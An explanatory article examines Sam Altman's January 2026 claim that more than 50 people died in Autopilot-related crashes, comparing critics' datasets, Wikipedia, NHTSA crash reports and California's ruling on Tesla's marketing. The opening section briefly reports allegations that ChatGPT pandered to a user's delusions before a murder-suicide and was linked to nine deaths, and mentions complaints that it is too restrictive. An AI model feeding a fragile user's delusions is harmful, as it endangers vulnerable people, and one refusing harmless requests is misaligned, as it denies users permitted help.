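# Tesla Autopilot deaths and Sam Altman's January 2026 reply to Elon Musk

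## The exchange of January 2026 and the terms it uses

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that the electric-car maker Tesla introduced in the mid-2010s. It keeps a car at a set distance from the traffic ahead and steers it within its lane while the driver watches the road. People have died in crashes with the system switched on, and Tesla, its critics, regulators and courts have disagreed for years over how much of the blame lies with the software, the driver or the company. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, warned people against OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT because of deaths linked to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "apparently" more than 50 people had died in crashes related to Autopilot.

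### The posts

Musk and Altman argued on X, Musk's social network. On Monday 19 January, Musk shared a report of a murder-suicide by a man who had held delusional conversations with ChatGPT. He wrote, "This is diabolical. OpenAI's ChatGPT convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide!" (NDTV, 2026), and added that a safe AI must be "maximally truthful-seeking and not pander to delusions".

On Tuesday 20 January, Musk then reposted a post by DogeDesigner, a crypto-focused influencer account, and added one line: "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT" (Shaikh, 2026, *Sam Altman Slams Elon Musk, Tesla Over Autopilot Crash Deaths*). The DogeDesigner post, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Don't Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT*, was worded fairly carefully. It said ChatGPT had been "linked to 9 deaths tied to its use", and that in five of the cases its interactions were "alleged to have led to death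 by suicide".

According to Gizbot's *Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT,” Musk Sparks Clash With Altman*, DogeDesigner gave no source for the numbers and Forbes could not verify them, though Futurism's *Quadruple It* also counted nine publicly reported deaths. Reporters soon restated the claim in stronger terms. NDTV wrote that the account had alleged the chatbot "had caused" nine deaths, and Shaikh wrote that it had alleged the model "was responsible for" multiple deaths. "Linked" is weaker because it fits any death that a lawsuit or news story connects with someone's use of a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot helped cause it. Musk had made a claim of the stronger kind a day earlier, when he wrote that ChatGPT "convinced" a man to kill.

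Altman replied within hours. Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide* quotes the reply nearly in full. He began with Musk's consistency: "Sometimes you complain about ChatGPT being too restrictive", and in cases like this "you claim it's too relaxed". Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, he went on, and some of them "may be in very fragile mental states". OpenAI felt a huge responsibility to do its best, but these were "tragic and complicated situations that deserve to be treated with respect", and it was hard to protect vulnerable users with guardrails that still let everyone else benefit. Then he turned to Tesla:

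- "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot."
- He had ridden in a car using it only once, "some time ago", and it had struck him straight away as "far from a safe thing" for the company to put on sale.

Altman ended his reply by criticising Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI ("I won't even start on some of the Grok decisions"), and told Musk, "You take 'every accusation is a confession' so far". Four days earlier, California's attorney general had ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of people without their consent. Complex reported that Musk did not appear to answer.

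Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, but Musk left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026). By January 2026 he was suing OpenAI for up to $134 billion, claiming it had defrauded him. The suit failed in May 2026, when a jury found that he had filed it after the legal deadline, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (2026).

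### What Altman claimed

Altman ran several claims together, and they need different kinds of evidence.

- More than 50 people have died. This is a count, and crash records can bear it out or not.
- The crashes that killed them were "related to Autopilot". This is a claim about a connection, and its truth depends on what sort of connection he meant.
- Autopilot was not safe enough to release. This is a judgement about a product and a company's decision.
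- Musk complains that ChatGPT is too strict and also that it is too lax.
- Musk is badly placed to accuse anyone, because he is guilty of what he accuses others of.

The count depends heavily on how "related to" is read. The loosest reading covers any fatal crash of a car fitted with Autopilot. A stricter reading covers only crashes in which the system was engaged, meaning switched on at the moment of the crash or within a stated number of seconds before it. Even then, Autopilot may not have caused the crash, since another driver may have run a red light. A still stricter reading covers only crashes in which an investigator or a court found that the system, or the way Tesla designed it, contributed. The total shrinks with each stricter reading, and Altman did not indicate which one he meant.

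By writing "apparently", Altman indicated that he was repeating a figure he had read or heard, but he named no source for it. Musk had also just passed on an unsourced figure, DogeDesigner's nine. He did not indicate that it was second-hand, though he did not write a number himself. NDTV's report of the exchange cited a 2024 report that connected Autopilot with nearly 1,000 crashes and "over two dozen deaths", a rather different figure from Altman's.

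In his reply, Altman based his judgement that Tesla should not have released the system on one ride, which he did not date. He was honest to mention this, but one ride is weak evidence about software that Tesla has revised many times, and a passenger's alarm is a poor measure of a crash rate. The judgement may still be right, but other evidence would have to support it.

The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks. A chatbot can refuse harmless requests and also go along with a disturbed user's delusions, so a critic can make both complaints without contradicting himself. Altman more or less granted this when he described guardrails as a trade-off between vulnerable users and everyone else, because a company can get that wrong in both directions at once. The remark about confession and accusation concerns Musk's standing, and even if Autopilot had caused all 50 deaths, that would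 not settle whether ChatGPT had contributed to nine.

Each man was also more generous to his own product. Altman said that almost a billion people use ChatGPT, which encourages readers to see the deaths linked to it as few relative to its use, but he gave no figure for miles driven on Autopilot. He asked for respect for the complexity of the ChatGPT cases and did not extend it to deaths on the road, where the driver's role is complicated too. Musk has defended Autopilot as an improvement in safety, but he repeated a count of ChatGPT deaths without giving the number of users or expressing any doubt about the chatbot's role.

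### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and the driver's duty

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, rates driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1, the car gives continuous help with either speed or steering, and at Level 2 it helps with both. At both levels, NHTSA holds the driver "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and summarizes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor". Level 3 is the first level at which the system does the driving, with a human available to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within a limited area. NHTSA advises that even the most automated car a consumer can buy needs the driver's undivided attention.

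*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains that a car can turn at junctions and stop at red lights and still be Level 2, because the level is defined by the manufacturer making a human supervisor responsible for safety. People in the field sometimes call such cars "Level 2+", and the article suggests that an advanced one might be "indistinguishable from a fully automated robotaxi", a taxi with no driver. The level therefore indicates who has to watch the road, but it is a poor guide to how well the car drives or how much a driver will be tempted to trust it.

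Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both Level 2 systems. Autopilot, the simpler of the two, combines two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Autosteer keeps the car within a clearly marked lane. Tesla tells British customers that it designed Autosteer for motorways with a centre divider, clear markings and no cross-traffic. This is guidance, and the feature also works on other roads, since the same instructions include a speed limit that applies when Autosteer is active on surface streets.

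Tesla enforces the driver's duty in stages. Before first enabling Autopilot, the driver must agree to keep both hands on the wheel and to "maintain control and responsibility for your vehicle". A reminder appears on the screen each time the driver turns the system on. While Autosteer is running, the car measures the turning force (torque) that the driver's hands apply to the wheel. If there is too little, the car gives escalating visual and audible alerts, and a driver who keeps ignoring them loses the use of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. A camera above the mirror also checks whether the driver is paying attention. The torque sensor cannot detect that a driver with a hand on the wheel is looking at a phone.

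FSD, which Tesla now sells as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", does much more. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a car that follows a route to a destination, changes lanes, makes left and right turns, handles intersections and roundabouts, and works on any type of road, including city streets. Tesla's owner's manual, in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, still calls for "a fully attentive driver who is ready to take immediate action at all times" and warns that the driver may have to step in on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections.

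Altman mentioned only Autopilot. But people often use that name for all of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, and the headline of Shaikh's report referred to him questioning "Self-Driving Safety". Deaths with FSD engaged belong in his total only if he was using the name in that broad sense. Anyone counting "Autopilot deaths" has to decide whether to include them.

### The end of the Autopilot name

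On 22 January, two days after Altman's post, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. CBT News' *Tesla restructures Autopilot features* reported that new cars came with only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, and that buyers who wanted lane-keeping steering had to subscribe to FSD for $99 a month. Under NHTSA's definitions, this lowered the standard equipment from Level 2 to Level 1. Tesla was working to a deadline that California had set in December, and the change had no visible connection to Altman's post.

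The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, brought a case against Tesla in November 2023 over its advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a line on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. The judge wrote that Tesla's choice of names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

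The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its more capable package. On 17 February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

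This explains why Tesla dropped the name better than why it dropped the feature. California had objected to a word, and Tesla could presumably have kept selling Autosteer under a plainer one. Tesla more likely removed the feature for commercial reasons, as the title of the report *Tesla discontinues Autopilot in bid to boost adoption of its Full Self-Driving* indicates. Tesla was also making FSD subscription-only at the time, and planned to stop selling the package outright for $8,000 in mid-February, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*. Tesla made no such abrupt change in Europe, and its British website still used the Autopilot name in November 2026.

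Tesla complied with the ruling but disputed it. In a court filing dated 13 February, its lawyers called the decision "factually wrong" and "legally flawed", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). They argued that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing repeated statements that it did not make the car autonomous, and that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor. The warnings are hard to miss, but the judge objected to the names and claims that customers saw alongside them. The ruling concerned advertising. It supports the view that Tesla encouraged people to expect too much of the car, which matters for the company's share of responsibility, but showing that a particular driver believed the name and crashed as a result requires separate evidence.

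### Who investigates the crashes

That evidence comes partly from two federal bodies with different powers. NHTSA looks for safety defects across a whole model or system, and a defect finding can lead to a recall of every car affected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents. According to its account of its role, it is an independent agency that determines their probable cause and issues recommendations. It cannot make a car company follow them. An NTSB report can largely explain why one Tesla crashed, but the board's files cannot provide a total because it investigates only the road accidents that "the Board selects", in the words of the statute on govinfo. NHTSA gathers wider data through its Standing General Order of 2021, since amended, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds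 of impact.

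## Where the figure of more than 50 deaths comes from

There is no official worldwide count of people who have died in crashes with Autopilot engaged. In January 2026, the available sources included a dataset kept by critics of Tesla, a Wikipedia list that relies on that dataset, and the crash reports that Tesla files with NHTSA. The dataset and the list both gave totals above 50. The last published count from the NHTSA reports was 40, but it counted crashes instead of deaths and covered only the United States and fewer years.

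### A dataset kept by Tesla's critics

The most likely source of Altman's figure, directly or indirectly, is a public spreadsheet of fatal crashes involving a Tesla. It includes crashes in any country since 2013, "whether or not the Tesla or its driver were at fault". On 27 November 2025, its home page, Tesla Deaths' *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, reported 772 deaths. The compilers counted 65 of these as Autopilot deaths, including two that involved FSD. That update covered crashes through October 2025 and was current when Altman wrote.

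The dataset's compilers have a reason to want a high number. *Tesla Deaths* (2024), a copy of the dataset in the research archive Zenodo, lists its author as TSLAQ, a group of Tesla critics and short-sellers (investors who profit when a company's share price falls). Inventing deaths would be difficult because they work from crashes that received news coverage, which a reader can look up. Any bias would more probably show in the doubtful cases, where they must decide how much evidence is enough to call a crash an Autopilot crash.

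The headline figure includes "each claimed and confirmed" Autopilot crash. A claim may rest only on the word of a driver or a bereaved family that the system was on, while a confirmed case has stronger evidence. The compilers describe all of these as crashes in which Autopilot was activated, although a claim alone cannot establish that. They also offer the verified cases as a separate download.

The total has grown quickly. It was 19 on 20 December 2022, according to *Tesla Accidents on Autopilot*, a web page by the law firm Becker Law. By spring 2024 it was 44, according to *NHTSA Increases Official Report to 29 (out of 44) Deaths*, a post on flyingpenguin, a blog hostile to Tesla. It reached 51 in November 2024 and 65 a year later. Some of this growth probably reflects better information about old crashes, since the compilers also draw on NHTSA's data. "More than 50" describes the November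 2024 total exactly, and Altman may have come across that total because old figures stay on web pages for years.

### Wikipedia's two numbers

Wikipedia's list of Autopilot crashes included 65 reported deaths as of October 2025, 54 of which, according to Wikipedia, had been verified by NHTSA investigations or expert testimony. It also listed two deaths under FSD. The totals of 65 and two match the critics' dataset. Wikipedia's list is largely based on that dataset, so it does not independently support the total.

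The total of 54 fits Altman's words better than any other total from that time. Someone who had just read "65" would more naturally have written "more than 60". The wording doesn't make clear whether the 54 includes the two FSD deaths, but without them the total would still be 52.

"Verified" here means only that the system was on, but even so the label seems a little too strong. Shepardson and Dey reported in June 2026, in *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*, that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes with suspected driver-assistance use, involving about two dozen deaths. Many of the 54 must therefore rest on other evidence. Some may rest on expert testimony, and the others on Tesla's own reports to NHTSA, which the agency receives whether or not it investigates the crash.

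### Fatal reports in the federal data

Tesla files those reports under the Standing General Order. They are the best check on the other totals because they come from the company itself. Fortune (2022) reported five deaths in Teslas between July 2021 and mid-May 2022, and ten more in the next batch of data.

Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that manufacturers had reported by October 2024, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2024). The count closest in date to Altman's post also attributed 40 fatal crashes to Tesla, but out of 43. It comes from a later Verge article, copied on the same site, about the audit of Tesla's late crash reports that NHTSA opened in August 2025.

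This number is not very reliable. A running total should not fall from 45 to 43 unless someone has removed duplicates or changed the method. It would also be surprising if Tesla's fatal crashes had not increased while its reported crashes of all kinds rose from over 1,500 to over 2,300.

Fred Lambert, the editor of the news site Electrek, later found 57 reported fatalities in data running to 15 May 2026, according to *Tesla ADAS Crash Reports Hit Record Highs* (2026), a post on the blog of the car-accessories seller Basenor. If this count is comparable with the earlier one, the federal total passed 50 between August 2025 and May 2026, and it may have done so before or after 20 January 2026.

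Since then, reporters have added fatal crashes a few at a time without publishing a new total. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) found four in Tesla's reports for July 2026. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more that an ongoing investigation had identified. Adding these to the 57 to get 64 would be a mistake, because a newly identified crash may have been in the federal file for months.

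Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* shows how that happens. Its reporters take the place, month, time and vehicle from a federal report and look for a matching crash in the local press. One match was the crash that killed Kayleigh Page, 29, whose Model Y left a highway in Alabama in December 2025 and hit two trees. State troopers described a single-vehicle wreck and did not mention driver assistance, but Tesla had reported to NHTSA that the system was on. Page died before Altman's post, but neither the dataset's total nor Wikipedia's included her because both were last updated before her death.

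A count of fatal crashes is also lower than a count of deaths. The four crashes of July 2026 killed seven people. In one, in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, a Tesla turned left into the path of a motorcycle, and both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the car died. Lambert's 57 may be a count of crashes too, since the reporting form records the worst injury in a crash, not the number of dead. No one outside Tesla and NHTSA can split the 57 between Autopilot and FSD, because Tesla redacts the software version, as Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) pointed out.

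### The tallies side by side

A newer, similarly named tracker, Tesla Death, gives a far higher figure than the critics' dataset, Tesla Deaths. On 25 October 2026, it listed 795 Tesla deaths, including 104 Autopilot deaths and six FSD deaths. Its overall total is only 23 higher than the one Tesla Deaths published eleven months earlier, but its Autopilot total is 39 higher. New crashes can hardly explain that difference, so the two sites are probably labelling the same crashes differently.

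The site does not identify its compilers, who have made mistakes both in applying the Autopilot label and in omitting it. They list a death in Katy, Texas, under Autopilot, although NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had engaged FSD and then manually overridden it. They list a death in Batavia, Illinois, without an Autopilot label, although Electrek had matched that death to a report in which Tesla verified that driver assistance was on.

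| Tally | Date | Number | Countries | Years | Deaths or fatal crashes | FSD included? | Evidence of engagement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Deaths | 27 Nov 2025 | 65 | Worldwide | 2013 to Oct 2025 | Deaths | Yes, 2 | A claim is enough |
| Wikipedia, reported | Oct 2025 | 65 | Worldwide | 2016 to Oct 2025 | Deaths | Yes, 2 | A published report |
| Wikipedia, verified | Oct 2025 | 54 | Worldwide | 2016 to Oct 2025 | Deaths | Unclear | NHTSA investigation or expert testimony |
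| Federal reports, in thevergetoday.pages.dev | Aug 2025 | 40 | US | Mainly from mid-2021 | Fatal crashes | Yes, not separable | Manufacturer's report of use within 30 seconds |
| Federal reports, in Basenor | Data to 15 May 2026 | 57 | US | Mainly from mid-2021 | "Fatalities", possibly crashes | Yes, not separable | Manufacturer's report of use within 30 seconds |
| NHTSA special investigations, in Shepardson and Dey | June 2026 | About 24 | US | From 2016 | Deaths | Yes | Suspected use, in crashes NHTSA chose to investigate |
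| Tesla Death | 25 Oct 2026 | 104 | Worldwide | 2013 to Oct 2026 | Deaths | Listed separately, 6 | No stated rule |

These numbers can't be added together because they largely count the same people. The critics' dataset includes the federal reports, Wikipedia takes its total from the dataset, and some entries in the newer tracker have federal report numbers. Page's death, for example, appears in the federal data, the newer tracker and Electrek's list. Adding the dataset's 65 to the 40 federal crashes would give 105, but would count many of the dead twice.

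### Why reports of the exchange gave a lower figure

NDTV gave a lower figure alongside Altman's without explaining the difference. The lower figure matches a review that NHTSA closed in April 2024, which examined 956 crashes and found that 29 were fatal. It was an obvious number for a reporter to use because it came from a government agency and had received wide coverage.

The review does not contradict Altman, because it covered only US crashes and was almost two years old by January 2026. Krisher (2024) gave an even smaller number from the same investigation, reporting that NHTSA had found 14 deaths in 467 crashes involving Autopilot. The two dozen deaths in the special investigations do not confirm the lower figure, because NHTSA chooses which crashes to investigate in this way and the total was never meant to be complete.

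flyingpenguin compared the critics' count of 44 deaths with NHTSA's 29 and suggested that Tesla was covering up the rest. Missing data may well explain part of the gap. But the critics' list covers the whole world and includes deaths in which Autopilot's involvement is only claimed, so it would exceed a US review even if Tesla had disclosed everything.

### The death of Gao Yaning

Altman posted his reply ten years to the day after one of the first deaths on these lists. On 20 January 2016, Gao Yaning, 23, was driving a Tesla Model S on a highway near Handan in northern China when it hit the back of a road sweeper. Traffic police held him mainly liable, according to Gasgoo's *Tesla fatal crash case in China*. For months, as far as the public knew, his death was an ordinary road death, so no list of Autopilot crashes could have included it.

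The crash became a claimed Autopilot death in September 2016, when the driver's father, Gao Jubin, went public with a lawsuit against Tesla. *China court hears case over Tesla fatal crash* (2016) reported that the family believed Autopilot had been on and accused Tesla of overstating what the system could do. Gao asked the Beijing court for an investigation into whether it had been on. He also wanted an apology for how Tesla had promoted the feature, according to Jalopnik's *Two Years On, A Father Is Still Fighting Tesla Over Autopilot*.

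Tesla neither accepted nor denied the claim. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Tesla Says It Is Investigating a Fatal Crash in China* (2016), the company said it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot was engaged, because the car was too damaged to send its log data to Tesla's servers. But the log survived on a memory card in the car, and a third party began examining it for the court case.

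In February 2018, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that Tesla had acknowledged that Autopilot was on. ecns.cn's *Tesla confirms 'Autopilot' engaged in fatal crash in China* (2018) repeated this as a plain confirmation, but the evidence was less direct than that headline suggests. Yicai Global reported that CCTV had quoted a lawyer without making clear which side the lawyer represented. Gasgoo reported that Tesla called the investigation report incomplete and promised to cooperate until the examiners delivered their final results.

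Whether Gao's death counts as confirmed therefore depends on the rule. If press reports of an admission are enough, it counts as confirmed from 2018. If expert testimony is required, confirmation has to wait for the examiners' final results. If an NHTSA investigation is required, the death can't be confirmed, because the agency does not investigate crashes on Chinese roads. The US federal data exclude his death under any rule. Wikipedia counts 54 of 65 claimed deaths as confirmed, and an admission or an expert's report could confirm any of the other 11.

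The case also shows how easily a finding that Autopilot was on can turn into a claim that it caused the crash. According to other outlets, CCTV reported that Autopilot had been on. Yicai Global wrote that Tesla had admitted its self-driving feature "was responsible for the collision". Tesla's reported admission did not go that far, and the police had held the driver mainly liable.

### A verdict on the number

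"More than 50" is a fair, slightly cautious count of the people worldwide who had died by late 2025 in crashes where there is reasonable evidence that Autopilot, or in a few cases FSD, was on at impact or shortly before. Altman's phrase "related to" is accurate if it means the system was on.

The figure is plausible even without the critics' dataset. The federal file contains no crashes from before 2019, so adding earlier deaths doesn't count anyone twice. The 40 fatal crashes plus the deaths of Gao, Joshua Brown in Florida in 2016, Walter Huang in California in 2018 and a pedestrian in Japan in 2018 give a total of at least 44 deaths. That total excludes later deaths abroad, any deaths beyond the first in each crash, and any fatal crash left out of the count of 40.

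The highest published federal count at the time was 40 fatal crashes, so the figure of more than 50 deaths is not an official US total. It is also not a count of people whom Autopilot killed. One of the deaths that Electrek matched to a federal report was of a driver in Mesa, Arizona. The driver's Tesla was standing still on a motorway at three in the morning, with driver assistance on, when another vehicle hit it from behind. The system may well have caused the death if it stopped the car there, but the public record does not show why the car had stopped.

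## How fatal crashes are reported, and what the reports leave out

The Mesa crash is in the federal data because Tesla reported it, and the public file holds only what carmakers send to NHTSA. A death can be missing because Tesla never learned of the crash, learned of it late or decided it did not have to report it. The file can also include deaths from crashes in which the Tesla was not at fault.

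### From impact to the public file

At about 8:31 a.m. on 22 August 2026, a Tesla heading south on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, ran off the left side of the road and crossed the grass median. It hit a tree and slid into the northbound lanes, where it struck a Chevrolet SUV. The SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman, 68, died. State police reported that the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found no press coverage that mentioned driver assistance.

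A Tesla can record a crash in its event data recorder (a device that stores readings from the moments around an impact), on video, and in data it sends to the company over the mobile network. Electrek reports that Tesla holds all three types of record for a fatal crash in Moraine, Ohio. The transmitted data matter most for reporting because they can reach Tesla almost immediately, even if nobody at the scene knows that driver assistance was on.

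Tesla then has to decide whether the crash is reportable. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, a crash qualifies if it happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States and a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. At least one of these must also have followed:

- Someone died.
- Someone went to hospital for treatment.
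- A vehicle in the crash hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user".
- An airbag went off in any of the vehicles.

A fatal crash counts even if the person who died was not in the Tesla, as in Eastman's case. A collision between two other vehicles also counts if someone alleges that the Tesla's steering or braking contributed to it.

Tesla has five calendar days to report, starting when it receives "notice" of the crash. NHTSA counts news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits as notice, as well as data from the car, and a company may not wait to verify the facts before reporting. The fine for violating the order can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

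If Tesla later learns something important, such as that an injured person has died, it must update its report by the middle of the following month. But it doesn't have to seek out this information, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Someone who dies in hospital weeks after a crash may therefore still be recorded as injured, which lowers the death count.

NHTSA posts the reports on its website every month but leaves out the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. Tesla's report on the Vineland crash was public by 15 October, less than eight weeks after Eastman died. Tesla listed the car as a 2021 Model Y and its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

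### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 extension

NHTSA issued the current version of its crash-reporting order on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June. The main change for fatal crashes is that some reports once due within one day are now due within five. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information, and it dropped the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had nothing to report.

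Another change affects crash totals more than death totals. NHTSA used to require a report when a vehicle in a Level 2 crash had to be towed away, even if nobody went to hospital and no airbag deployed. It kept that rule only for more highly automated vehicles. A fall in Tesla's reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore be due to the narrower rule, while any rise would have occurred despite it.

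NHTSA keeps crash reports from before 16 June 2025 in a separate archive, so anyone who downloads only the current file will miss four years of crashes. A third file covers crashes in which the company did not state what type of automation was on. Duplicate reports can inflate the count, because NHTSA can't always tell when two reports describe the same crash.

In 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. The order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect this information, and its last three-year approval dated from March 2023. NHTSA proposed an extension in March 2026 and received fourteen comments. In May it responded in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) and asked the budget office for another three years. It also plans to make the order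 a permanent regulation.

NHTSA rejected most of the changes that commenters wanted. One asked it to stop collecting Level 2 reports, but NHTSA answered that these reports had informed numerous investigations. Others wanted independent checks on what companies report, which NHTSA thought would slow reporting. Some also asked for figures on miles driven. The agency described the order as an early warning of defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can request mileage during an investigation, but the public file will continue to list crashes without miles driven.

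### Crashes that Tesla does not hear about

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot review in April 2024, it said that Tesla receives data from a crash only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Even then, Tesla mostly gets data from crashes that set off airbags or similar explosive devices, such as seat-belt tensioners. NHTSA found that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off airbags. As a result, the crash records undercount crashes.

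The 18 percent figure covers crashes of every severity. Tesla probably misses a much smaller share of fatal crashes, though no one has published an estimate. Fatal crashes are usually violent enough to set off an airbag, and they attract police, reporters and lawyers, any of whom can notify Tesla.

The reporting gap is likely to be widest in two kinds of crash. In one, the impact or a fire destroys the equipment that would have alerted Tesla, as happened in Gao Yaning's crash. In the other, the car hits a pedestrian or motorcyclist hard enough to kill but perhaps not hard enough to set off an airbag. News coverage may not help. When Leonidas Davis, 55, died on his motorcycle in Moraine, every outlet that Electrek checked called the vehicle that hit him "a sedan". It was a Tesla Model X, and Tesla did report the crash. If Tesla had relied on news coverage, it would have had no reason to connect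 the death with one of its cars.

These gaps are worse at companies whose cars transmit less data. NHTSA warns that such a company may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that driver assistance was on. Electrek calculates that Tesla files about 85 percent of all Level 2 crash reports, partly because it has better data and partly because people drive so many miles with its systems on. The reports therefore probably undercount Tesla's crashes but overstate its share of the industry total.

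### Late reports and the federal audit

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit (AQ25002) of Tesla's crash reporting. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes "numerous" reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla sent many in a single batch and others one at a time. It told NHTSA that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault.

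NHTSA listed 123 late reports, about one in twenty of the crashes Tesla had reported by then. A late report is not necessarily a breach, because the deadline runs from the day Tesla learned of the crash. If faulty equipment did keep Tesla from learning of a crash, the company may have met the deadline, but the crash would still have been missing from the public file for months.

NHTSA set out to test that explanation with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September. The agency asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash and what had caused the delay. It also asked for a list of every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, and about communication modules in the cars that may not have worked as designed, excluding those damaged in a crash. A broken module would hide crashes just as a destroyed antenna would, but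 Tesla could have been expected to notice and repair it.

NHTSA had also received allegations of crashes that happened while Autopilot or FSD was on. Customers had told Tesla about them, but Tesla might never have reported them. In September NHTSA asked Tesla for a list of these, but in a revised letter of 10 October it asked instead how Tesla handles a complaint or lawsuit that the company's own data do not support. The order may leave room for dispute about such cases, because its definition of notice covers unverified allegations that a crash happened and that someone died but does not expressly cover an unverified allegation that driver assistance was on.

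In its October letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla attributed the crash to a drunk driver, according to a headline in The Independent. If NHTSA concludes that Tesla should have reported the crash, the omission left four deaths out of the data. The agency also asked whether Tesla had finished searching the older data that its systems had failed to process.

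Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla told NHTSA on 12 January 2026, eight days before Altman's post, that answering several investigations at once, including the one into late reports, was "unduly burdensome" and affected the quality of its responses. NHTSA has announced no finding, and in mid-October 2026 Electrek still described Tesla as under investigation over its reporting.

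Late reporting makes any current total too low. It can also create a false trend, because a batch of old crashes looks like a sudden rise when counted by filing date.

### Crashes that someone else caused

Because of the 30-second window, the file can also include deaths that the software didn't cause. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds. If a driver switches Autopilot off, changes lanes by hand and hits another car within that time, the crash still qualifies. A crash that was entirely another driver's fault can qualify too. The order also covers crashes in which the driver tried to turn the system on during those 30 seconds but it did not turn on.

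NHTSA counts some crashes in which driver assistance was off at impact because a driver who sees danger will often brake or grab the wheel just before the crash, which switches the system off. Excluding those crashes would miss cases where the software had steered into danger and the driver had tried to escape it. Drivers can also be confused about whether they or the car are in control, which may be why a refused attempt to turn the system on counts.

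In May 2026 NHTSA defended the 30-second window on these grounds, and added that changing it would make new data hard to compare with old. It invited research on the question. Tesla uses a five-second window in its own safety statistics. The longer window helps an agency find crashes to investigate, but it is too long for working out what the software did wrong.

### What Tesla blacks out

Readers could tell the blameless crashes from the others if the reports included an account of what happened. NHTSA's form has fields for a narrative of the crash, the version of the driver-assistance software, and whether the car was within the system's operational design domain (the conditions the maker designed it for). The order lets companies claim only these three fields as confidential business information.

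Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports for every year since 2019, according to Electrek's analysis, and it withholds the other two fields in nearly all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

Tesla's stated reason is that it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public. This concern has some merit, because rivals could learn from thousands of descriptions of how Tesla's software behaves, and Tesla would be disclosing far more than companies that file only a few reports. But competition better justifies withholding a software version than a whole account of a fatal crash. NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow and lets them black out single phrases of the narrative. The other large carmakers publish their narratives even though they also compete with one another.

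In 2026, several commenters, including the transport departments of Texas and Virginia, raised with NHTSA the public availability of the data. The agency replied that federal law stops it from releasing properly claimed business secrets, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what companies mark as secret. NHTSA's investigators can read the full text.

The redactions hide the cause of a crash. The public can still see that the crash was fatal and that driver assistance was on, so the redactions do not lower the reported number of deaths. But outsiders cannot check who is right when Tesla blames the driver and a critic blames the car.

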